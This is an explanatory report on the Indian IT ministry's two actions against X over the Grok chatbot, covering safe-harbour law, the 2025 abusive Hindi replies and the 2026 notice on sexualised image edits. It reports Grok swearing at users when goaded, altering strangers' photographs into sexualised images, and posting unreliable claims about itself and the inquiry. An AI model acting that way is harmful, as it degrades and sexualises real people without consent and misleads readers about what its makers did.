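# X's response to the Indian IT ministry over Grok's abusive and sexualised outputs

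## Grok, X and the Indian rules for online platforms

India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) has twice taken up the behaviour of the chatbot Grok with X, formerly Twitter. The first case, in March 2025, concerned abusive slang in Grok's Hindi replies. Unnamed government sources said the ministry had held informal talks with the company but had sent no formal notice. In January 2026, the ministry sent X a notice about Grok's sexualised images of women and children. Unnamed officials later said that X had taken material down and promised to follow Indian law.

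### How Grok comes to post on X

Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, xAI, makes Grok. People can use it privately, in a tab on X or in a separate app, but the Indian complaints centred on a public feature that X opened in early March 2025. When a user mentions @grok in a reply to any post, the chatbot generates an answer from the request and the surrounding posts, then publishes it underneath the request from the Grok account. By the end of 2025, a user could also reply to a stranger's photograph with an instruction to alter it, and the altered version would appear in the thread whether or not the person in the photograph had agreed.

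Grok's answer in a thread is therefore a post like any other. It has its own address on X, other users can share or report it, and X stores it and shows it to whoever opens the thread. If Grok gives a rude or obscene answer in a private chat, only the user sees it, and the platform has nothing to take down.

The ownership of X and xAI changed between the two episodes. In mid-March 2025 they were separate firms, both controlled by Musk. On 28 March 2025 Musk announced that xAI had bought X in an all-share deal, so by January 2026 Grok's maker owned the platform. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026 and now owns both. The January notice nonetheless went to X Corp, the company that runs the platform, and LiveLaw's *Union Govt Writes To X Corp Over Alleged Misuse Of 'Grok' AI* (2026) describes Grok as a service that X itself developed. That description is imprecise because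 xAI developed Grok, and the distinction between the two companies has some legal significance.

### Section 79 and safe harbour

X is an intermediary under Indian law, meaning a business that stores or transmits information for other people. PRS India's *Rules and Regulations Review* classes social media sites, internet providers, search engines and online marketplaces as intermediaries. Such firms could hardly operate if they were liable for everything their users wrote, and in 2008 Parliament amended the Information Technology Act, 2000 (the IT Act) to exempt them. Section 79 contains this exemption, usually called safe harbour. MeitY's *Standard Operating Procedure to curtail dissemination of Non-Consensual Intimate Imagery (NCII) content* (2026), a guide for victims of such images, reprints the section in full.

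Sub-section (1) protects an intermediary from liability for third-party information that it hosts or makes available, whatever other laws provide. Under sub-section (2), the intermediary either must do no more than provide access to a system that carries other people's information, or must not start the transmission, choose who receives it, or select or modify its contents. It must also observe "due diligence" and follow the government's guidelines.

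Sub-section (3) removes the protection if the intermediary has conspired in, aided or induced the unlawful act. Under clause (b), it also removes the protection if the intermediary learns, or the government notifies it, that somebody is using material on its service to commit an unlawful act, and it fails to remove that material quickly. In *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015), the Supreme Court limited this knowledge to a court order or a government notification, so that platforms need not judge every complaint themselves.

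Scroll's *‘Deeply concerned’* (2025) explains that if a platform loses safe harbour, it becomes liable for the content in question. The loss itself carries no fine or ban, so any penalties come from the other laws that the content breaks. For sexual images, the ministry named, among others, the IT Act's sections on privacy, obscenity, sexually explicit material and sexual material involving children, the general criminal code, and the Protection of Children from Sexual Offences Act, 2012. Under the IT Act, publishing sexually explicit material or sexual material involving children carries up to five years in prison on a first conviction. Section 85 of the Act extends liability from a company to the people who run its business.

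Section 79 contains no procedure for the government to "withdraw" safe harbour, though ministers and newspapers often use that word. Safe harbour is a defence, and a court would decide whether X still had it once somebody had brought a case over particular posts. A ministry can assert that a platform has failed the conditions, and it can encourage a prosecution, but its letter does not by itself determine whether the defence applies.

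### The duties in the IT Rules

The guidelines that section 79 refers to are the Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules, 2021, or IT Rules. Rule 3 applies to every intermediary. Rule 4 adds duties for any "significant social media intermediary", which is one with more than five million registered users in India. The ministry treats X as a significant social media intermediary. The government has amended the Rules several times, so the duties below are given as they stood in January 2026.

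Rule 3(1)(b) requires a platform to make reasonable efforts, both on its own part and with its users, to keep certain kinds of material off its service. These include content that is obscene or pornographic, invades bodily privacy, harms children or breaks any law in force. Swearing is not itself listed, though some swearing will amount to obscenity or gender-based harassment. Because the rule requires reasonable efforts and sets no deadline, a single post containing such material does not prove a breach.

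Rule 3(1)(d) does set a deadline, requiring a platform to remove unlawful information within thirty-six hours of gaining "actual knowledge" of it. Until November 2025, a notification from the government or an authorised agency was enough to start the thirty-six hours. MeitY's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2025* (2025) tightened this from 15 November. Actual knowledge now arises only from a court order or from a reasoned written intimation by a senior official, normally a Joint Secretary or above, or for the police a specially authorised Deputy Inspector General or above. The official must state the legal basis and the nature of the unlawful act, and give the specific web address or other identifier of the material. A Secretary, the top civil servant in a department, reviews all such intimations every month. On this wording,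 a general complaint that a chatbot is producing indecent pictures does not start the thirty-six hours for any of them, because the specific pictures have to be listed.

Many of these intimations travel through Sahyog, a portal run by the Home Ministry's cybercrime centre that passes takedown notices from government bodies and police to platforms. By late April 2025, 65 intermediaries were on the portal, according to a government status report to the Delhi High Court (2025). The Wire's *Supreme Court Stays HC Proceedings Challenging Legality of Sahyog Portal* (2026), citing figures obtained by the Indian Express, reports that officials sent more than 2,300 blocking orders through it to 19 platforms in the year to October 2025. X has refused to join. According to Bar & Bench's *Supreme Court stays High Court cases involving challenge to Centre's Sahyog portal*, X objects that section 79(3)(b)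 only describes how a platform loses its immunity and gives officials no power to order blocking. X argues that the government must instead use section 69A of the IT Act, which has separate procedural safeguards dating from 2009.

Rule 3(2)(b) is more useful for sexual images because it doesn't require an official to act. Once the person in the picture, or someone on their behalf, complains, the platform has twenty-four hours to take "all reasonable and practicable measures" to remove the image or disable access to it. The rule covers material that on its face exposes a person's private area, shows full or partial nudity or shows a sexual act. It also covers electronic impersonation, "including artificially morphed images", which describes a good part of what users were asking Grok to make. But the twenty-four hours begin only when someone complains, so the victim has to find the image first,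 and Grok can produce new images in seconds, faster than people can report them.

Rule 4(1)(a), which applies only to large platforms, requires X to appoint a Chief Compliance Officer, a senior employee resident in India who is responsible for the company's compliance with the Act and the Rules. If X fails in its due diligence over third-party information, the officer can be held personally liable after a hearing. This is why the ministry addressed its January notice to that officer. The role also gives the government someone it can reach in India when decisions about Grok are made in the United States.

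Rule 4(4) requires large platforms to "endeavour" to use automated tools to find depictions of rape and child sexual abuse, and exact copies of material they have already removed under rule 3(1)(d). According to LiveLaw's summary, the ministry's notice treats the rule as a broader duty to deploy proactive technology against obscene content in general. In the guide for victims, MeitY relies on the rule to ask platforms to compute a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, of each reported intimate image and search for further copies. Hashing works well against re-uploads but does little against an image generator, since each new picture has a new fingerprint. A newly made image of an adult in a bikini may also fall outside rule 4(4).

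### Whether Grok's output is other people's information

Safe harbour covers third party information, which the Act defines as information "dealt with by an intermediary in his capacity as an intermediary". This definition is nearly circular and does not settle how to treat a chatbot's output. X acts as an intermediary when it carries an insult typed by a user, but if Grok composes the insult in reply to a user, it is unclear whether X is carrying somebody else's speech or publishing its own.

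X can argue that Grok resembles photo-editing software. Grok produces nothing until a user asks, and in the image cases the user supplies the photograph and dictates the change, so most of what is unlawful about the result comes from the request. The ministry's notice gives this argument some support, since the passage quoted by LiveLaw describes Grok as "being misused by users". In March 2025 X could also have argued that a different company made Grok, so the Grok account was formally just another customer posting on the platform. The two companies merged later that month, which made this argument much weaker, though X Corp still goes to court under its own name.

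The conditions in section 79(2) weigh against safe harbour for Grok's outputs. A service that writes the reply or draws the picture does more than provide access to a system, and it is hard to see how it could do so without selecting or modifying the information. The argument that the user requested the output is much stronger when somebody orders a particular image than when somebody asks an ordinary question and gets abuse back, because in the second case the offending words come from the model.

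Indian courts had not settled the question by January 2026, and the government had mostly acted as though it did not arise. In *X in India*, the technology policy researcher Waghre (2025) recalls that the then junior IT minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, accused Google's chatbots of breaching rule 3(1)(b) in November 2023 and again in February 2024, over political answers, without specifying how the rule applied. Soon after the second complaint, MeitY told platforms to seek its permission before offering "unreliable" AI models to Indian users, then dropped the requirement under heavy criticism. The January 2026 threat to X's safe harbour likewise presupposed that safe harbour covered Grok's posts. If it did not, X had no immunity to lose over them, and the police could have opened a case without waiting for the ministry.

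This question affects X's liability more than its duty to remove content. Rule 3(2)(b) covers content that a platform has "hosted, stored, published or transmitted", with no exception for content its own software made, so X could not refuse a victim's complaint on the ground that Grok generated the material. In February 2026 an amendment expressly brought AI-generated material under the Rules, as Bar & Bench's *Centre amends IT Rules to regulate AI generated content* (2026) describes, but the Rules cannot change the definition in the Act.

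### X's dealings with Indian orders

Under Musk, X has tended to obey individual Indian orders while contesting the powers behind them. Twitter had sued over blocking orders in July 2022, before Musk's takeover, and lost in the Karnataka High Court, which imposed costs of five million rupees (about $58,000). As Waghre recounts, Musk said in April 2023 that India's laws were strict and that he would comply rather than risk having employees jailed, yet X appealed against the ruling that October. In February 2024 X publicly disagreed with government orders that carried possible fines and imprisonment, and called for their publication. It challenged section 79(3)(b) and Sahyog in a filing dated 5 March 2025, shortly before the row over Grok's Hindi. Orders from the Railways Ministry to remove posts about a deadly crush at New Delhi station had prompted the suit. Ford (2025), in *India*, quotes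 X's description of the Sahyog portal as "an impermissible parallel mechanism". Justice M. Nagaprasanna dismissed the suit on 24 September 2025. Five days later, according to Scroll, X said that it "respects and complies with Indian law" but would appeal. It did so on 14 November, Arvind (2025) reported in *X moves HC against Sahyog portal order*. X was still fighting the government over takedown powers when the January notice about Grok arrived. On 22 July 2026 the Supreme Court stayed the appeal and three related cases while it considered the government's request to transfer them all to it. X had also been directed to join Sahyog in a separate case in Gujarat, and on 14 August it asked the High Court there to modify that direction, according to LiveLaw's *X Moves Gujarat High Court Seeking Modification Of Direction* (2026).

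## The abusive Hindi replies of March 2025

Grok's Hindi replies became news with an exchange on 15 March 2025, ten days after the date on X's suit against the government. An X account called Toka asked, "Hey @grok, who are my 10 best mutuals?" Mutuals are accounts that follow each other. When Grok did not answer, the user tried again and added a Hindi swear word. The Tribune's *X Chatbot Grok spawns meme fest after its Hindi replies* shows that Grok then posted a Hindi obscenity followed by ten names. Firstpost's *Is Elon Musk's Grok AI in trouble in India* (2025) prints more of the reply, in which Grok said it had no exact data on who followed whom and had used mentions instead, then told the user to stop crying.

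The BBC's *Why Elon Musk's Grok is kicking up a storm in India* describes the insults as misogynistic and quotes a later post from Grok: "I was just having fun, but lost control." The BBC reports two million views for that response, while Inc42's *Centre Seeks Clarification From X On Responses Of Its Chatbot Grok* (2025) reports just over 80,000 for Grok's replies. The outlets may have counted different posts or on different days.

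Other users soon found that they could provoke the same behaviour. According to NDTV's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Goes Desi, Unleashes Hindi Slang And Sassy Comebacks*, they goaded Grok into using local slang, and it replied with slang in Hindi, English and regional languages. The Delhi police account also joined in, asking whether Grok had ever received a traffic ticket.

### Questions about Modi and Rahul Gandhi

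Users also asked about politics. A satirical account asked Grok who was honest, Prime Minister Narendra Modi or Rahul Gandhi, the best-known opposition leader. *Unfiltered with Grok* (Kapoor, 2025) recounts that other users called the chatbot a coward while they waited. Five minutes later Grok named Gandhi, citing "public perception trends" and criticism of Modi for dodging accountability, and added that it was not afraid of anyone. The account had asked for one name, which left little room for a careful answer.

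More answers of this kind followed. The BBC quotes Grok as saying that Gandhi had the edge in formal education and that Modi's interviews "often seemed scripted". In another reply, Grok called Modi one of the most communal politicians in India, where the word means stirring up one religious group against another. The News Minute's *AI vs BJP* reports that when users asked for the top peddlers of fake news, Grok listed several supporters of Modi's Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP).

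BJP supporters responded by asking for lists of "anti-Hindu" accounts. Waghre notes that Grok often disputed the claims in their questions. He had the impression that its answers mostly leaned away from right-wing views, though nobody had done a statistical analysis. The swearing was less partisan. The Free Press Journal's *User And Elon Musk's AI Abuser* (2025) attributes the coverage in India largely to expletive-laden answers that mentioned Rahul Gandhi, his party colleague Sonia Gandhi and Bollywood celebrities.

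### What officials told reporters

The officials in the March reports are all unnamed. On 19 March the news agency PTI quoted sources who said the IT ministry was talking to X to find out why Grok was using Hindi slang and abuse. "They are engaging with us," the sources said of X in the PTI report, which The Week published as *IT Ministry examining issue of Grok using Hindi slang abuses*. According to Storyboard18 and Inc42, the television channel CNBC-TV18 reported the same day that the government had also asked for an explanation of the replies and for information about Grok's training data.

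*Govt seeks clarifications from xAI following controversial responses by Grok* (Singh, 2025), published that evening, differed slightly from PTI's first story. Singh's sources said the government had put its questions to xAI, and the report linked those questions to Grok's statements about Modi and the BJP, while PTI had mentioned only abusive language.

It is unclear whether the swearing or the political answers bothered the ministry more. An official told The Hindu that the objection was mainly to the profanity, according to The Wire's summary of the report. PTI's story of 20 March, however, opened with "unpalatable" answers about politicians. The timing does not settle the question, since both spread in the same few days.

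On 20 March another agency, ANI, quoted sources who said the ministry had sent no notice to X or Grok. Lokmat Times' *Meity has not sent any notice to X or Grok* (2025) carried the story and quoted a source who said the ministry was in talks "to understand what law it is violating". The ministry had therefore begun its inquiry before identifying an offence. The sources added that the ministry's earlier advisories to social media companies remained valid, but did not say which one Grok's replies had breached.

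It was also unclear whether anyone had been harmed. *Grok AI's Abusive Response on Social Media* (2025), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, classes one article on the affair as background information because the article described no actual harm and no plausible imminent risk.

Officials took a slightly harder tone on 21 March. According to Greater Kashmir's *India may take criminal action against 'Provocative' Queries* (2025), official sources told The Times of India that users and the platform could face criminal action over questions that provoked inflammatory answers. A senior official told The Economic Times that the government was "deeply engaged" with X and expected "swift action", but did not specify the action.

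As of 30 March, the ministry was still examining the matter. A senior official quoted in *When AI chatbots talk up a storm in India* (Aryan, 2025) compared Grok to a child who picks up swear words from adults without understanding them. The official said the government had powers under sections 69 and 79 of the IT Act but would first have to see whether there were any violations.

### User, model maker or platform

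Agrawal (2025) reported in *Govt 'in touch with' X over Grok's responses* that officials were considering whether liability lay with the user who wrote the prompt, xAI as the maker of the chatbot, or X as the intermediary that gave people access to it.

The case against users depended on what they had typed. An official told Hindustan Times, in a remark that The Wire repeats, that the prompts behind Grok's answers were not always visible and that "we need to look at what the user also asked". In the mutuals exchange, both the prompt and the reply were public, but they leave the user's responsibility unclear. The user swore first, but had asked for a list of accounts, not abuse. Someone who tells Grok to insult a named politician in Hindi bears much more responsibility for the result.

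Grok's swearing raised the question of how far a developer is responsible for what its model learns from training data. Nikhil Pahwa, who founded the technology policy site MediaNama, told the BBC that Grok mirrored the tone of X because it had been trained on X. The official who compared Grok to a child reasoned the same way. But Srikanth Velamakanni, co-founder of the AI company Fractal, explained to Aryan that after training a model on raw text, developers fine-tune it on labelled examples and correct it further with human or AI feedback. A company can use those later stages to discourage swearing. Gautam Shroff, a computer science professor in Delhi, pointed out that it can also have a second model screen each answer for profanity. xAI had therefore either chosen to let Grok swear in public or failed to prevent it.

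Rohit Kumar of The Quantum Hub, a public policy firm, told CNBC-TV18 that Grok's public answers could spread harmful content directly on X and put the company's safe harbour at risk. In an April article for ThePrint, *AI regulation gets trickier with Grok. India needs adaptive, not reactionary policies*, the director of the Esya Centre, a technology policy think tank, asked whether Grok was part of X's intermediary service at all. The director noted that Perplexity, a chatbot from an unrelated company, also operated on X, and asked whether different rules would apply to it. The director added that speech is not unlawful in India merely because it offends people. To restrict speech, the government has to bring it under one of the grounds in Article 19(2) of the Constitution, such as defamation, morality or public order.

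The closest thing to an official answer came on 20 March, when PTI asked a government source whether X could be held responsible for what Grok generated. "Prima facie, it seems Yes. It is my personal view," the source replied, adding that the point still needed legal scrutiny. ThePrint's version of the PTI story, *X may be held responsible for Grok generated content*, has "may be" in its first line, while The Week's, *X responsible for Grok generated content Govt source*, has "will be". Both carry the same quotation, which supports only "may be".

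The source was also more cautious about section 79(3)(b) than the headlines were, saying that the courts would have the final say and that a platform could be prosecuted only if it failed to obey an authorised order. The officials who spoke about Grok described no such order against its replies, so X had not yet disobeyed one.

### X's side

X said very little publicly. Ministry sources described the company as "engaging", but none of the officials quoted mentioned a post that X had removed or a promise that it had made. NDTV's *Grok AI's Use Of Hindi Expletives Triggers Row, Musk Responds With Emoji* (2025) recorded that Musk reacted to the BBC's report on the affair with a laughing-face emoji on 22 March. This suggests that Musk found the coverage funny, but it doesn't show what X's staff were telling the ministry.

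Neither X nor xAI appears to have publicly explained the Hindi replies, apologised for them, announced a change to Grok in response, or answered questions about training data. Kapoor wrote to xAI and the ministry for an article of 9 April, but neither replied.

One possible reason for the silence is that Grok was behaving roughly as advertised. When xAI launched Grok in November 2023, it wrote that the chatbot had "a rebellious streak" and advised people who hate humour not to use it.

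xAI did explain itself over a different scandal four months later. In July 2025, after Grok had posted antisemitic comments, the company apologised and blamed in part an instruction to "follow the tone and context" of the user, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* (2025). Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", as PolitiFact quotes. A chatbot that copies the user's tone would behave much as Grok did in the mutuals exchange. But xAI was explaining the July posts, and whether the same instruction was in force in March is unknown.

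### Grok's posts about the inquiry

Grok posted about the government's questions, and some outlets treated the posts as its response to the accusations. On 19 March it wrote that the Indian government had asked X about Grok's replies and training data, and that this "might've caused a brief glitch". It added, "No shutdown—just scrutiny!" In another post, quoted by Firstpost, it claimed that politicians disliked its honesty and wrote, "They prefer control, not candor!"

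Grok generated these posts. It can draw on X and the web as well as the thread it is answering, and its replies can appear without an employee seeing them first. The first post opens with "Honestly, I didn't stop responding!", which reads like a reply to someone who had asked whether it had. Grok gave the time as 10:24 a.m. Pacific time, or 22:54 in India. Singh's story about the government's questions had come out at 21:23, so Grok could have taken the news from press reports, and its post does not independently confirm that the ministry asked about training data. The "glitch" looks like a guess, and the remark about control would be a startling official statement from X about a government it was facing in court.

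Grok's claims about itself and India were unreliable in other ways. In a conversation with Kapoor, it gave a figure of "tens of millions" for its interactions with Indian users, which Kapoor could not verify. It also gave India's press freedom ranking as 159th, which was correct, and later as 150th. For the same reason, Grok's reply "I was just having fun, but lost control" is not an apology from xAI.

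The account sometimes posts the company's own statements, which are easy to confuse with the chatbot's posts. During the July scandal it posted, "We are aware of recent posts made by Grok", which Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025) attributes to xAI. That statement referred to Grok in the third person and described what the company was doing. The March posts are written in the first person, as the chatbot, and do not commit anyone to any action.

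### The comparison with Gemini

The government had reacted much more sharply to Google a year earlier. In February 2024 a user asked Google's Gemini whether Modi was a fascist, and it answered that some experts had described policies he was accused of implementing as fascist. The junior minister Chandrasekhar responded with his second complaint against Google, alleging breaches of criminal law as well as the IT Rules. The ministry's short-lived demand for prior permission followed. Aryan adds that the ministry sent Google a notice and that Google promptly apologised.

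Grok's answers about Modi were at least as pointed, and Grok also swore. Yet no minister accused X by name the way Chandrasekhar had accused Google, and sources stressed that X had received no notice. Waghre calls this a notable shift in tone.

Several commentators attributed the government's caution to Musk's position in Washington. Manish Tewari, an opposition MP, mocked the government as too anxious to please Donald Trump and Musk to send a notice. The Free Press Journal pointed in an editorial to trade talks with the United States, new Indian partnerships for Musk's Starlink satellite service and Tesla's hopes of entering the market. Waghre raised the same business interests. The explanation is plausible, but no official gave it, and there were more ordinary reasons for caution. The ministry had been forced to retract its 2024 demand, the Karnataka High Court was due to hear X's suit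 on 27 March, and the IT Rules do not specifically list swearing.

Waghre was more troubled by how the ministry acted. Officials openly described "informal discussions" with X outside any set procedure, while an unnamed source raised the possibility of prosecuting people for their prompts. Waghre argued that due process and Indian citizens would suffer. A reasoned notice identifies the posts at issue and the law they break, and the company can challenge it in court. In private talks, officials can press for changes without naming a law, and the company can agree to them without its users finding out. The threat to prosecute users was even vaguer, and Waghre could not tell whether the source had volunteered it or was answering a reporter's question.

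PTI's source said on 20 March that a legal view on X's responsibility would be firmed up "soon", but the ministry does not appear to have published one. Later, as the ministry was finishing its rules on labelling AI-generated content, IT Secretary S. Krishnan said the rules would place duties on both providers of AI tools, including Grok, and social media platforms, according to Outlook Business' *AI Labelling Rules Nearing Finalisation*. Those duties do not settle who is liable when a chatbot abuses somebody. The Free Press Journal has since reported that Krishnan indicated existing laws may no longer be sufficient for AI. The ministry's next known action against X over Grok was in January 2026, this time a formal notice with a 72-hour deadline, as The Wire (2026) reported.

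## The January 2026 notice and X's replies as officials described them

On 29 December 2025 MeitY sent an advisory to every intermediary in India, complaining that platforms were not acting strictly enough against obscene and unlawful content. ThePrint's *Act on obscene, unlawful content or face consequences* (2025) reports that the ministry told them to review their moderation and their enforcement against users immediately, and warned that both platforms and users could be prosecuted. The advisory mostly restated existing duties and was not aimed at Grok. The point-by-point summary in SCC Online's *MeitY Advisory to Social Media Platforms on Unlawful Online Content* mentions neither the chatbot nor AI. But four days later the ministry cited the advisory against X as a warning the company had already received.

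On 31 December the ministry summoned executives from X's India team, and two senior ones attended, according to Mint's *Inside the 48-hour Grok crisis that put X in MeitY’s crosshairs* (2026). Officials feared that people could use Grok's image editing to shame and harass others, including politicians, and the executives showed them how the editing prompts worked. As an example, one person told Mint that if users showed Grok a photograph of Musk among other technology executives and asked it to remove "the most racist person", it might remove Musk.

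Storyboard18's *India issues formal notice to X over alleged misuse of Grok AI* (2026), which summarises Mint's report, adds X's defence. X argued that Grok drew on sources that nobody had publicly debunked, and that users' prompts, not the AI acting independently, produced most of the objectionable content. The argument about sources might answer a complaint from a politician whom Grok had insulted, but it does not address the use of Grok to undress women in photographs, which was not yet the main complaint at the time of the meeting. X repeated the argument about prompts in January.

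The officials told X to comply with Indian law, and X's India staff passed the matter to the company's global compliance team. X had been without a designated head in India since its policy chief, Samiran Gupta, left in September 2023, so the two executives probably could not promise changes to Grok.

Over the next two days, users had Grok make large numbers of sexualised images of women, and many people complained. Priyanka Chaturvedi, an opposition MP, wrote to the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, on 1 January, according to India Today NE's *MP Priyanka Chaturvedi flags misuse of AI tool ‘Grok’* (2026). She wrote that men were using fake accounts to post women's photographs and prompting Grok to "minimise their clothing and sexualise them", and that they were also targeting women who posted pictures of themselves. She added that "Grok is enabling this behaviour by adhering to such requests",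 as quoted in The Tribune's *MeitY writes to X over "misuse of Grok AI" for obscene content*.

The ministry's notice the next day followed her letter closely, including the point that women who posted their own photographs were also targets. The notice's emphasis on fake accounts probably comes from the letter too. That emphasis is a little odd, since anyone could use an ordinary account to ask Grok to alter a stranger's photograph. Vaishnaw said that a parliamentary committee had recommended "tough intervention" to make social media accountable for what it publishes, according to Storyboard18's *Social media must be accountable*.

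### The notice of 2 January

The ministry sent the notice at about 7 p.m. on Friday 2 January. One of Mint's sources said it surprised X, because the meeting two days earlier had ended without a decision. The notice's contents are public, unlike those of the March 2025 talks. The state broadcaster announced it that night in News On AIR's *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issues notice to X* (2026), and a news report, *'Grave violation of dignity'*, reprints the whole letter, which bears the name of Ajit Kumar, the ministry's joint secretary for cyber laws.

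Kumar directed X to immediately begin a "comprehensive technical, procedural and governance-level review" of Grok to ensure that it did not "generate, promote or facilitate" nudity, sexualisation or other unlawful content "in any form whatsoever". X had to examine how Grok processes prompts, generates answers and handles images, along with its guardrails, the filters and instructions that make a model refuse a request. The direction covered what Grok generates as well as the content X leaves online. Taken literally, it would stop Grok from drawing even a nude figure who resembled no real person.

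The ministry also told X to enforce its terms of service and AI usage restrictions by suspending or terminating the accounts of users who broke them. X had to remove unlawful content already in circulation without delay, within the time limits of the IT Rules and "without vitiating the evidence". To prosecute someone, police need to know which account the prompt came from, and X might erase that record if it deleted the post and the account.

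Kumar held the required rank, but the letter lists no web addresses or other identifiers, so X could dispute whether the letter started the 36-hour removal period for any particular picture.

X had 72 hours, most of them over a weekend, to submit an Action Taken Report. The ministry wanted the report to set out:

- the technical and organisational measures X had adopted or proposed for Grok;
- the role and oversight of the Chief Compliance Officer;
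- X's action against offending content, users and accounts;
- how X complied with section 33 of the Bharatiya Nagarik Suraksha Sanhita, the code of criminal procedure, which obliges people to report certain offences, including organised cybercrime.

The ministry cited rule 4(9) of the IT Rules, which lets it seek further information from large platforms, when it asked for the report. It also required "ongoing, demonstrable and auditable compliance". "Auditable" suggests that someone outside X should be able to check, but the ministry named no auditor, standard or date.

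The ministry wrote that failure to comply "shall result" in X losing its safe harbour exemption under section 79. This overstated the ministry's powers, since that decision belongs to a court. The ministry also warned that X, its responsible officers and offending users could face legal consequences "without any further notice". Besides the IT Act, the general criminal code and the child protection law, it listed the Indecent Representation of Women (Prohibition) Act, 1986, and the Young Persons (Harmful Publications) Act, 1956. LiveLaw notes that the ministry copied the notice to the Home Ministry and the national commissions for women and for child rights, among others.

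### X's reply and the request for specifics

X asked for two more days, according to Sinha (2026) in *India Cautiously Locks Horns with X Over Grok ‘Undressing’ Controversy*. Outlook Business' *Govt Extends Deadline for X to Submit Report on Grok AI* reports that the ministry agreed and moved the deadline to 5 p.m. on Wednesday 7 January. The Times of India's *Government not satisfied with X response on Grok misuse* quotes a government official who was still "hopeful of a positive outcome".

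X replied on 7 January but did not publish the reply, so its contents are known only from officials' descriptions. PTI's sources, in ThePrint's *Reply not adequate* (2026), described it as long and detailed. In it, X said that it respected Indian laws and that India was a big market for it, and outlined strict takedown policies for misleading posts and non-consensual sexualised images.

A senior official gave The Hindu a similar account in *X tells IT Ministry it is ‘in compliance’ with Indian law* (2026). The official said X insisted that it was already complying and pointed to its existing ban on intimate pictures produced or distributed without the subject's consent. CNBC-TV18 reported that X blamed the problem mainly on misuse by users, not on any systemic failure or design flaw. Storyboard18's *X responds to MeitY notice on Grok misuse* (2026) reports that X offered to suspend and remove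 accounts that broke its policies. Outlook Business' *Grok Content Concerns* adds that X said it had already blocked the content the government had flagged.

These accounts are consistent with each other and mostly describe policy that X already had. The remark about the size of the Indian market may have been meant to show goodwill, but it is not a legal argument. PTI's sources called the reply "not an eyewash nor defiant, but certainly not adequate". They said it lacked details of takedowns, the specific action X had taken over Grok's obscene content, and steps to prevent a repeat. The official told The Hindu, "They have not given us specifics," and described no commitment from X to add safeguards to Grok.

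The ministry then asked for those details, but reports differ on when and how. PTI wrote on 7 January that the ministry had already asked and wanted an immediate answer. Early the next morning, Athrady (2026), in *Grok AI row*, also reported that the ministry had told X its reply was inadequate and had asked for more. But on 8 January a source told The Times of India that the ministry "is going to ask for specific steps". Citing government sources, Outlook Business described a second notice, and TelecomLive's *MeitY flags gaps in X reply on Grok misuse* described a "follow-up notice".

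Officials most likely told X on 7 January that its reply fell short, then sent more detailed questions over the next day or two. None of the reports reproduces a second notice or gives its date, signatory or deadline. PTI later referred to "the first notice", which implies that there was another, but did not describe it. The ministry read rule 4(9) as covering requests for clarification, so it could have sent X its questions without issuing a new notice. "A request for more details" is therefore a safer description than "a second notice".

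### Punishing users or changing Grok

X proposed to act against users who asked Grok for sexualised images, and Musk was saying the same in public, but officials wanted Grok to stop generating the images.

X has a better case than the officials acknowledged. The ministry had itself blamed misuse by users and told X to suspend offenders, and X could see which account had typed each instruction. Image editing has many lawful uses, and a filter strict enough to stop every indecent result will also refuse some harmless requests. The IT Rules required only reasonable efforts from X. The risk of losing an account may well deter people, especially those who post under their own names.

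Suspending accounts will not do much to deter people with fake accounts, the people the ministry had complained about, because they can open new ones. By the time X suspends anybody, the picture is online and others may have copied it. A refusal built into Grok works against every user, including those X has not yet caught. X's group of companies also controlled the image generator, so it could stop such pictures from being made, which a platform cannot do when a user uploads a picture made elsewhere.

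Officials told The Times of India that X had relied on broad assurances about policy and user liability. They wanted to know "what changes will be made, how quickly and how they will be enforced". The officials had the stronger argument, because suspending users is a poor replacement for a filter that refuses requests for abusive or sexualised content, though it is a useful addition to one.

IT Secretary S. Krishnan was one of the few officials to make the legal point on the record. He told CNBC-TV18 that platforms "cannot escape from their duty or liability simply by pleading" safe harbour, a remark Storyboard18 repeated. This is a correct reading of section 79, but it does not settle whether due diligence in January 2026 included building particular filters into an image generator.

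PTI's sources also said that the immunity covered intermediaries like X, not Grok itself. If so, the immunity the ministry was threatening to remove had never applied to Grok's images.

The government later wrote its preference for prevention into the Rules through an amendment of 10 February 2026, which requires platforms to deploy "reasonable technical measures", according to Prokerala's *Govt to ensure internet remains free from obscene content, deepfakes* (2026). X could fairly argue that the duty was less explicit when it replied.

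In early January, X said little publicly about technical changes to Grok in India. According to an automated response that CNBC-TV18 received, which Grok generated, xAI had "strict guidelines" against non-consensual content and had "hidden the media feature". This response is no better evidence of what xAI had done than Grok's posts about the 2025 inquiry.

### The reported admission of 11 January

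On Sunday 11 January, government sources told PTI that X had accepted its mistake and would comply with Indian laws, according to ThePrint's *X ‘accepts its mistake’, assures it will comply with Indian laws* (2026). The sources said X had blocked around 3,500 pieces of content, deleted over 600 accounts and would not allow obscene imagery in future. Storyboard18's *After MeitY notice, X takes down obscene Grok content, deletes 600 accounts* (2026) reported that sources also mentioned "enhanced measures" to prevent Grok from generating such content. The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk's X 'Admits' Mistake Over Grok Obscenity* (2026) reported that officials considered the blocking and deletions a significant step towards resolving the issue.

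X does not appear to have publicly confirmed the admission or either figure. The phrase "accepted its mistake" comes from unnamed officials describing what X had told them, and none of these reports quotes X directly. Ten days later, Deshpande and Anam (2026) wrote in *Analyzing Regulatory Gaps Revealed by India’s Response to the Grok Debacle* that X "admitted to failures", without mentioning the officials.

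Four days before the reported admission, X had insisted that it was in compliance. It may have changed its position under pressure, or officials may have described a milder statement as an admission. According to Outlook Business, X had already acknowledged in its first reply that the issue was serious, which is not the same as accepting fault. X had reason to avoid a plain admission that a prosecutor could quote, and officials had reason to announce a success. Officials also did not explain what the mistake was. It could have been letting Grok make the images, removing them too slowly or sending the ministry a vague reply.

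The figures are more credible than the admission because they are specific and X is not reported to have disputed them. They are still hard to interpret, because officials did not say what dates they covered or how many of the 3,500 items were Grok's images and how many were users' uploads or text. Officials also did not separate pictures of adults from pictures of children.

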